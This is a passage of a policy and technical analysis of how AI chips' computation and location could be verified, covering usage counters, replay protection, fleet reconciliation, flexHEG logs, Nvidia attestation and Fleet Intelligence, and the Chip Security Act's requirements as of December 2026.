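If the owner withholds a report that covers a single interval, the operations in that interval stay hidden unless the verifier notices the missing report number. If each report instead gives the chip's lifetime total, any later report includes the missing work. A falling total also means that the owner has reset the meter or rolled it back. But an owner can make the chip look idle by replaying last week's total, and the totals alone don't expose this until the chip's next genuine report. Reports of lifetime totals therefore still need a nonce or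 a report number.

The usage counter must also be large enough not to overflow. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 64-bit counter of single operations would overflow after about five hours. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets aside 96 bits per chip, enough for about 2.5 million years at that speed.

Across a fleet, stale totals can hide a great deal. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 days, together they perform

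10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If the owner submits totals from the start of the month for 2,000 of the chips, those chips appear to have done nothing that month, which hides about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The owner would need to submit stale totals for 6,142 chips to bring the visible total below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Next month's genuine totals would expose the work, but the training run could be over by then.

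### Adding up a whole fleet

To reconcile the totals, the verifier can proceed as follows:

1. It takes a list of every chip the owner holds, with each chip's public key and last accepted total.
2. It names an epoch, and every chip signs its lifetime total together with that epoch's marker.
3. It checks the signatures, accepts one reading per chip and subtracts the previous total from each.
4. It rejects impossible results. A total cannot fall, and no chip can add more than 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days.
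5. For each chip on the list without a reading, it adds that maximum.

Under Step 5, the owner gains nothing by withholding readings. If 2,000 are missing, the verifier still calculates a total of 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule overstates usage for an honest owner with broken chips, but 50 broken chips would add only 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or 0.5 per cent.

The common epoch stops the owner from choosing a convenient moment to read each chip, such as just before a burst of work. With an epoch of one hour, the timing of the readings can change the fleet's total by at most 3.6 × 10²² operations. A chip should also sign a reading when it changes owners, so that its work is neither left out nor counted for both.

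A chip missing from the list of chips being counted adds nothing to the usage total, however good its meter is. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore proposes an international directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner, with random inspections to check the directory. Existing US records can't replace it because licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now, as Avellar and Grunewald note.

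The owner can commit to all the readings with a Merkle tree. If each node also includes the sum of the readings below it, the root fixes the fleet's total. For example, if four chips have readings of 3, 5, 2 and 4, the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 6, so the root contains 14. To prove that the third chip's reading is in the tree, the owner reveals that reading, the fourth chip's hash and reading, and the first pair's hash and sum. The verifier recomputes the hashes and checks that 2 + 4 = 6 and 6 + 8 = 14. The same check for a fleet of 10,000 chips takes 14 steps instead of two.

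The owner signs the root before learning which chips the verifier will check. The verifier then asks for the signed reports from a random sample of chips, and each report must match its place in the tree and contain the current epoch marker. If 2,000 of the 10,000 readings are false, a sample of 20 has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. Verifiers can also compare roots to check that the owner gave them all the same readings.

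### Claiming the same operations for two training runs

A correct fleet total doesn't show what the chips were doing. Suppose an owner has permission for training runs A and B but never carries out B. The owner uses 4,000 chips for run A, 4,000 for a secret run C, and 2,000 to serve customers, then puts the usage reports from run A's chips into the files for both A and B. An inspector who checks each file separately finds valid signatures and the expected number of operations. The declared uses also add up to the fleet's total, because the invented run B is as large as run C.

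Run identifiers expose this. The regulator issues an identifier for each run, and each chip signs a breakdown of its operations by identifier, along with the increase in its lifetime total. The verifier can then arrange the results in a table, here in units of 10²⁴ operations:

| Chips | Run A | Run B | Customers | Increase in lifetime totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,000 | 10.4 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 |
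| 4,001 to 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 8,001 to 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The figures in the middle row don't add up, and run B has no operations of its own. If the owner counted the first group's work for both runs, the row would total 20.8, but the meters recorded only 10.4.

However, the chip gets the identifier from the owner's software, so the owner could label run C's work as run B. The owner could also register one long run as several short ones, each starting from the model the previous one produced. To detect these tricks, the verifier needs evidence that connects the operations to a particular model.

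Honest accounts may also differ from the meter readings, because chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is about as large as the work that the 2,000 stale totals would hide, so the verifier needs to know how much recalculation to expect.

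Training software can also get the count wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a job on 288 chips where the program Megatron-LM overstated the number of operations about threefold because it assumed that parts of the model were larger than they were. A comparison with a separate measure of chip utilisation revealed the error. An owner could deliberately overstate the operations in a permitted run in the same way to hide those used in a secret one.

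### flexHEG: a count that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne propose to attach the count to the data itself. Their design, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), adds a small security processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-evident or tamper-resistant enclosure. The processors count the operations that contributed to each result:

1. The chip switches off and on again to clear its memory. Its security processor creates a new session identifier with a count of zero.
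2. As the chip works, the processor raises the count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole log, which lists a separate count for every session that may have influenced the data.
4. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log. For sessions already there, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip X performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip Y, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single number, Y would return a count of 3,000, X would add its own 2,000 again, and the total would be 5,000. With separate entries, X's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for Y, which makes 3,000. Replaying an old log doesn't lower the count, because the receiver keeps the higher value. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log with a million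 sources would take about 30 megabytes.

An owner could still try to "launder" operations by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. The processors therefore hash and log all data from outside. An auditor can inspect the data and confirm where it came from, or the system can accept only data whose hash is several months old. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per workload and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations this way would take at least 30 months.

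*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the logs as receipts that an auditor can trace back to a model's random starting values. Unlike a usage meter, the receipts may leave out work that never reached the final model, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. A model's count can therefore be lower than the usage of the chips that trained it, and a regulator who wants to limit both needs both totals.

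The security processor still has to measure the operations correctly. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, the chip's instructions or its power consumption. To depend less on accurate reports from the AI chip, they would place the security processor on the path that data takes in and out, for example in the network card, and have it recalculate a random part of the results. A prototype already measures power at high resolution, but the complete system exists only as a design. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready by 2027. They estimate that if manufacturers instead had to build it into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

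### Testing whether a chip is busy

Existing chips offer much less protection. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) starts from the premise that someone who controls the host can reset an AI chip's counters and forge or suppress their readings, but does not demonstrate this. The study examines whether a verifier can detect heavy use without trusting the counters, the host or the chip.

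They set the chip four kinds of task and timed its answers:

- *A hash puzzle*: the chip tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target.
- *A delay function*: the chip squares large numbers in a sequence that parallel processing cannot shorten.
- *Matrix multiplication*: this occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
- *A memory test*: the verifier fills part of the chip's fast memory with random data. At random times, it sends nonces that the chip must hash together with the data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's slower main memory to make room for a model, the answer comes late.

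Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the same chips during the tests. On an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller chip, a larger model delayed the hash puzzle more than a small one. On an H100, larger models also slowed the matrix task. For the memory test, the H100 held 60 gigabytes of random data. Over 550 measurements, moving the data to the server's memory delayed the answers by more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit beside the data and forced part of it out, which also caused a visible delay.

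The first three tasks used extra power and slowed the customer's model when they ran continuously. The memory test had little effect on power use or the model's speed, but by design it occupied much of the chip's memory.

These tests don't count operations, so they cannot replace a meter, but they could check an owner's claim that 2,000 chips stood idle. A small model that fits beside the random data might escape the memory test. The owner could also have an idle chip of the same model answer for a busy one, which Monfared and colleagues accept. Challenging all the chips at once, with different data for each, would make this substitution harder, because one H100 cannot hold two blocks of 60 gigabytes. The study sets no threshold for a suspicious delay and gives no rates of false alarms or missed cheating, so a regulator could not yet penalise an owner for a slow answer.

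### Signed receipts for single workloads

A receipt can also describe one piece of work. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for inference, the use of a finished model to answer a request. The protected program that runs the model signs a record with hashes of the model, the request and the response. This IETF draft from March expired on 2 September. Its protection against replay relies on four fields:

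| Field | Rule for the verifier | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `cti`, a random identifier for each receipt | Reject identifiers already seen | The verifier has to store them |
| `eat_nonce` | If the verifier supplied a nonce, require a match | The field is optional |
| `sequence_number` | Check that it rises, and treat gaps as missing receipts | It starts again when the program restarts |
| `iat`, the time of issue | Reject receipts that are too old | On Amazon's system, the time comes from the host |

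Tsyrulnikov requires deployments that need strong protection to use the nonce, the record of identifiers, or both. The identifier stops an owner from submitting one receipt twice to the same verifier.

Receipt numbers start again at 1 when a program restarts, so the owner can omit the last receipts issued before a restart without being detected from the numbering. For example, if a program issues receipts 1 to 60 and then restarts, the owner can withhold the last ten. The verifier then receives 1 to 50 followed by a new number 1, with no gap. A counter that continued across restarts would show that ten were missing. Adding this counter as a new field would require a new version of the format, because verifiers must reject fields they don't recognise.

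AIR receipts also give running time and peak memory but no count of operations, and the format doesn't cover training. In compute accounting, they would help explain part of a chip's total. A regulator could rerun a sample of requests, estimate the operations for the rest and compare the result with the meter's total. Adding the estimate to that total would count the same work twice.

### Logged weight snapshots

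Shavit's 2023 proposal links a chip's work to a particular model through the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the work, copy the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and keep a hash of the copy. If the owner could predict these moments, they could swap in false weights just before each snapshot.

The firmware would either store the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign the hash and send it to a trusted server. In the second case, the chip would not resume work until the server confirmed receipt, so an owner who blocked the message would also stop the chip.

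The owner would keep a record of each training run's data, settings and intermediate weights. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already proposed signing the root of a hash tree over such a record and revealing parts on request. An inspector would rerun short segments and check that the record leads to the weights in the snapshot. To stop owners from presenting one long run as several short ones, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number.

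Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips to catch a large run. Snapshots count as evidence only after the run passes the threshold, so suppose a run performs another 10²⁵ operations beyond it in 30 days. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, this takes at least 3,858 of the 10,000 chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips would save at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip would therefore hold evidence with a probability of

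0.386 × 0.95 = 0.37

and six chips would be enough for a 94 per cent chance of finding some. Smaller runs in larger fleets are harder to catch. Shavit calculates that finding a run the size of GPT-3's, 3.14 × 10²³ operations, among 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

Detecting a false training record remains unsolved. Shavit notes that researchers had already fooled an earlier method of checking records, and leaves a provably secure one to future work. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds several tests, but a verifier can rerun only a small part of a training run because rerunning segments takes so much computation. Petrie and Aarne include memory snapshots among the simpler options for flexHEG. They warn that manual audits could take much of skilled engineers' time and reveal trade secrets, and they would put most research effort into automated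 checks.

### Capturing evidence without trusting the chips

Some researchers doubt that rival states will ever trust the same chip or security processor, because a manufacturer could hide a flaw that inspection would be unlikely to find. They would record the data that enters and leaves groups of chips and recheck a sample:

1. Simple devices on the network cables copy the traffic and hash it. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the owner keeps the data.
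2. The verifier later selects some hashes at random.
3. The owner loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the site, which both sides monitor.
4. Those computers repeat the recorded work. They report only whether the results match and whether the rules allow the work.

The owner cannot substitute an older record, because its hash would not match the one the verifier already holds. If 3,000 randomly selected records all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.1 per cent of all records are false, whatever the size of the data centre.

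Sampling doesn't detect work that left no record, so the verifier also has to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors outside the chips, which could count the hours each chip is active. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days make 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 80 per cent of those hours, the remaining 1.44 million are enough for 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, the same number as in the 2,000 stale totals. Even if the verifier requires 95 per cent to be accounted for, the owner could hide 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

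Critics reply that this approach still depends on a trusted list of chips, since nobody can put recording devices in an unknown data centre. The devices must also cover every route out of the monitored area, including hidden radio links and signals through the power cables. For training, they may have to record the very fast connections between chips, which is much harder than recording customers' requests. Rechecking is also difficult because, as Shavit notes, small hardware differences make repetitions of the same training run diverge, so the verifier must allow some error or require the owner to perform the arithmetic in a fixed order.

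Petrie and Aarne would instead establish trust by publishing the security processor's design and comparing randomly selected processors with it. Each AI chip could also have three security processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and decide by majority if they disagreed. A rival state would then need to trust two of the three manufacturers, though it might still worry that one of them could sabotage the chip. Recorded traffic could also help check the meters, because an owner who understated a chip's total would have to hide the matching data from the recording devices too.

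## What do current chips do, and what would US law require?

Secure usage meters exist only as designs and prototypes. But Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI can already return signed evidence about their own software in response to a nonce. Nvidia also offers a monitoring tool that estimates where a customer's GPUs are. In December 2026 the US Congress was close to making some kind of location check a condition of exporting such chips.

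### One Nvidia attestation, from nonce to result

Nvidia runs an online verifier called the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the service's result can contain and what each entry means. A check proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a nonce, and Nvidia's software on the host computer passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU measures its software, puts the measurements and the nonce into a report, and signs the report.
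3. The host sends the report and the GPU's certificates to Nvidia's service.
4. The service checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia, and that they have neither expired nor been withdrawn.
5. It verifies the report's signature, compares the nonce in the report with the one that went into the GPU, and checks that the report and the certificate give the same firmware identifier.
6. It fetches reference files with the expected measurements for the driver (the program through which the host operates the GPU) and the vBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU). It verifies the signatures on these files and compares the expected values with the GPU's.
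7. It returns a result in the IETF's token format.

Step 4 has its own protection against replay. When the service queries a status server to check that each certificate is still valid, it includes a nonce in the request and checks that the reply contains the same nonce. An attacker therefore can't reuse an old reply that a certificate is valid after Nvidia has revoked it.

According to the descriptions in *GPU Claims*, the report that the GPU signs contains the nonce, the measurements, the driver and vBIOS versions, the chip's architecture and the firmware identifier. The service then adds its own findings:

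| Entry in the result | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | Nonce for this check | The verifier's request |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | Whether the report contains the nonce that went into the GPU | The service's comparison |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | Whether the GPU's signature is valid | The service's check |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the expected values | The signed measurements and Nvidia's reference files |
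| `dbgstat` | Whether the GPU's debugging functions are switched on | The service's finding |

A regulator has to compare `eat_nonce` with the number it sent, because an old report submitted with its old nonce would still pass the nonce-match entry. In an older version of Nvidia's software that customers run themselves, the customer's administrator generates the nonce, so a regulator would face the same problem as with Intel's client software.

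None of the entries shows how much the GPU has computed or where it is. The list also has no boot count, uptime or report number, so someone with old results could not use these entries to order them or tell whether any were missing.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's free monitoring service for organisations that run its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that Nvidia denied the service contained a kill switch, a means of disabling chips remotely.

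The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data such as power use, temperature, utilisation and errors, and streams them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them. It also obtains signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns pass or fail. These integrity checks run daily or on demand.

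Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. GPUs of the older Hopper generation, such as the H100, can join the service but get no integrity check, even though an H100 can produce signed evidence. *GPU Claims* describes the check of a chip's architecture as accepting only Hopper and the still older Ampere, but Nvidia has presumably not updated that description.

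In *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Tom's Hardware describes how Nvidia's software estimates a GPU's location from its telemetry (the operating data the agent collects) and from network delays. The three kinds of data have different protection:

| Data | How often | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of driver and firmware | Daily or on demand | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
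| Utilisation, power and temperature | Almost continuously | Not stated in Nvidia's announcement |
| Location estimate | Not stated | Not stated in Nvidia's announcement |

When Nvidia announced the general release, it said that the GPU's keys sign the measurements. It did not say whether the signature or a nonce also covers telemetry and location. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and a regulator would need to check the code for this before relying on the telemetry or location data.

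The answer matters because the agent runs on the owner's computer. Suppose chip 4471 is a Blackwell GPU and the owner moves it abroad on 10 April. A server in Singapore could relay each day's integrity check, which the chip would pass because its software has not changed. If the telemetry is unsigned, the owner could resend March's temperature and power readings with new dates. And if the delay measurements time the server instead of the GPU, the server in Singapore could answer them itself. Publishing the agent's source code lets customers see what it collects, but also makes it easier for a dishonest owner to modify it. The service would need some way to recognise a modified agent.

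A regulator could roughly estimate a chip's total usage from its utilisation. A chip that can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that rate for a week performs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. This calculation works only if the utilisation figure measures arithmetic, not the share of time that the chip was busy. Even then, the regulator would rely on a reading that passed through the owner's host.

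### The requirement of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool had until then been largely voluntary, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, although Tom's Hardware had already reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners.

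Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. By comparison, CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone. The first 100,000 GPUs may be the easiest to monitor, since owners with something to hide had little reason to join a voluntary scheme.

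TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. A neocloud therefore can't tell what will happen if some of its GPUs stop reporting, and blocking their reports could be its easiest way to cheat.

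It is also unclear how auditors would receive the evidence. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes the purpose as providing chip location information for US government audits. Fleet Intelligence lets customers download a report that includes their GPUs' current integrity status. If a customer gives an auditor this report, the auditor has to establish when the customer downloaded it and whether anyone has changed it since. It would be safer for the auditor to request a check on the spot with a new nonce and get the result directly from Nvidia's service.

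Customers may still have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a computer supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install the tool if it helped get GPU sales approved. He also worried that new US rules would burden customers who had already passed background checks.

Those rules took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that they extend licence requirements to exports of advanced chips to several countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with some exceptions. They also require a licence to supply chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China. A perfect location check would not help with this second requirement, because a Chinese company can use the chips over the internet while they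 stay where they should be. The regulator would need to know who rented each chip and how much computation they bought.

### Google, AMD and Huawei

Google already tracks its own AI chips, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (2025). The tracking is reportedly meant to protect chips in Google's data centres from theft and other security breaches. Google makes, owns and verifies those chips, so it can trust the host computers, whereas an export authority cannot.

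The US bill on chip tracking would apply to chips by export classification, so it would cover exports of AMD's advanced AI chips as well as Nvidia's. Customers who dislike the tracking could instead buy from Chinese makers such as Huawei, whose chips US law doesn't reach. To address this, the bill includes a waiver that would let the Commerce Department suspend the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if the department's other export powers had not dealt with the foreign competition. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

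### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act began as a May 2025 bill whose sponsors include Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Under this text, the Commerce Department would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which means any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other that Commerce adds.

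The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and lists these options:

| Option | Main condition | Wording on timing |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | They take place at the approved destination | "Periodic" |
| Attestations by a US company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable | They confirm that all the chips are accounted for; US companies and subsidiaries must also certify continuous, secure control of them | "Periodic" |
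| Ping-based location verification | It uses a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware | None |
| Other mechanisms or combinations | They show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip | None |

"Attestation" here means a company's declaration about its chips, which need not include signed evidence from the chips. A "ping" is a short message that a computer sends to time the reply.

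Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It might require pings from a neocloud in Malaysia but accept inspections at a site without an internet connection. The requirement would not apply to chips in the United States. It would take effect when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it would not by itself cover a chip that was already abroad and stayed with the same owner. But Commerce would gain the power to verify the location of chips already exported and to keep a record of where each one is and who uses it.

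If the text became law on 1 January 2027, its deadlines would be:

| Time allowed | Latest date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 30 July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 28 September 2027 | It publishes proposed regulations |
| 1 year | 1 January 2028 | It issues the final rule and requires the mechanisms |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | 1 January 2029 for the first | It assesses whether stronger mechanisms are necessary |
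| Up to 2 years after completing an assessment | 1 January 2031 for the first | It may require the stronger mechanisms |

The Chip Security Act has been revised to give the Commerce Department more time and more discretion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original bill with the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. The original gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, while the March version gives it a year. The original also obliged Commerce to require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, but later versions only allow it to do so.

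Under the June text, the final rule also "may", rather than must as in March, include a requirement to inform the government whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. A Reuters summary in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion, which is stronger than the June wording.

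### Does the bill require freshness?

The June text sets no maximum age for evidence, no interval between checks, and no limit on how long a chip may take to answer a ping. It doesn't mention nonces or signatures. Its closest thing to a freshness requirement is the word "periodic", which would allow annual audits, too infrequent to reveal chip 4471's six weeks abroad.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced either. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can bring the chips back for it, or move incriminating equipment out. Random or very short-notice inspections, alongside the scheduled visits, would address this. Commerce could add them without changing the text.

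Ping-based verification requires a live exchange, because an old message has no travel time to measure. But a ping without a signed challenge doesn't identify the chip that answered. The words "secure" and "trusted" suggest that the sponsors expect more than a bare ping. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) described Foster's plan as using cryptographic challenges, but the bill's text doesn't require them.

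Commerce could still require freshness in its regulations. A verification method would be hard to call "reliable" if an owner could pass with an old location report. The reporting provision also covers attempts to "spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" a mechanism, which would include replaying such a report. That provision helps only if someone detects the attempt, Commerce decides to include a reporting duty, and the owner can't use the "reasonable time" for repairs to bring the chip back.

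Two provisions limit how strong the first mechanisms are likely to be. Commerce has to use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, and the section doesn't direct it to mandate a location mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware. Adding circuits for Brands and Chaum's rapid exchange would be such a change. A secure usage meter is further outside the bill's scope, since the bill concerns where chips go, not how much they compute. An earlier draft postponed more invasive measures, such as telemetry, until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

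### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill that was to carry the act by 219 to 206 on 22 July, while an attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed on 14 July. Democrats had voted against opening debate because of military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, not because of the Chip Security Act. A news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks that week said that senior senators planned to include the act and two other export-control bills in the Senate version. By November, that version contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in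 defense bill*.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final package. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico calling this his first sign of support. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Scott's was the last approval the lawmakers needed. She cited people familiar with the negotiations, who said the bills had changed little and expected Congress to release the text as soon as that week. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Passage looked likely, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Until the text is out, the June amendment is only a guide to what the law would contain.

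### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions with him that the company could of course track its chips (summarised in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

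Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But it fits what Nvidia has since done in public. Requiring foreign neoclouds to use a location tool is hard to reconcile with claiming that no such tool can work. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed in 2025 also agreed with Foster that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology.

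The two sides may mean different things by "feasible". Fleet Intelligence shows that software can collect location data from a large fleet, but not that the software would catch an owner who cheats. The association has a stronger case when it calls the method untested, at least against dishonest owners.

### The dispute over backdoors

Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against building tracking functions or possible backdoors (hidden means of access) into its chips, and Beijing has denounced the three bills as using trade and technology as weapons. Customers in China or elsewhere might fear that a location-reporting function could also let the US government read data or switch chips off.

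CAIS Action Fund replies that location software would be open about its purpose and under the chip owner's control. The software would time a signal to locate the chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), without reading the owner's data or affecting the chip's work. The group also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Clipper Chip needed special hardware and a secret algorithm, whereas location checks could come in a software update.

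This addresses the concern about secret access well, but it makes cheating easier because the owner who controls the software is also the party the regulator suspects. A signed challenge can partly reconcile the aims of preventing secret access and preventing cheating, but it doesn't protect the timing.

The group also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the June text states only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (a geofence would stop a chip from working outside a set area). The Act therefore wouldn't order a kill switch, but it also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact. Foster's original plan went further. According to Reuters, he wanted regulators to find ways to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which resembles the offline licences Petrie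 proposed.

In 2025, CAIS Action Fund replied to privacy concerns by arguing that Nvidia's customers already share more revealing data, such as power use, and that location data would stay with companies unless there were evidence of diversion. The June text would let Commerce keep its own record of every exported chip's location and user, and oblige companies to supply the information. Keeping the record would be optional, but Rehman wants it to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Foreign customers worried about surveillance would probably see it as a reason to buy elsewhere.

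Supporters expect the opposite effect on sales. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) presents the mechanisms as a way to allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The June text asks Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips with these mechanisms. A foreign buyer would then accept tracking in return for easier access to American chips. Whether exporters could safely offer that bargain depends on details the bill leaves to Commerce, including how old a location report may be when an official relies on it.
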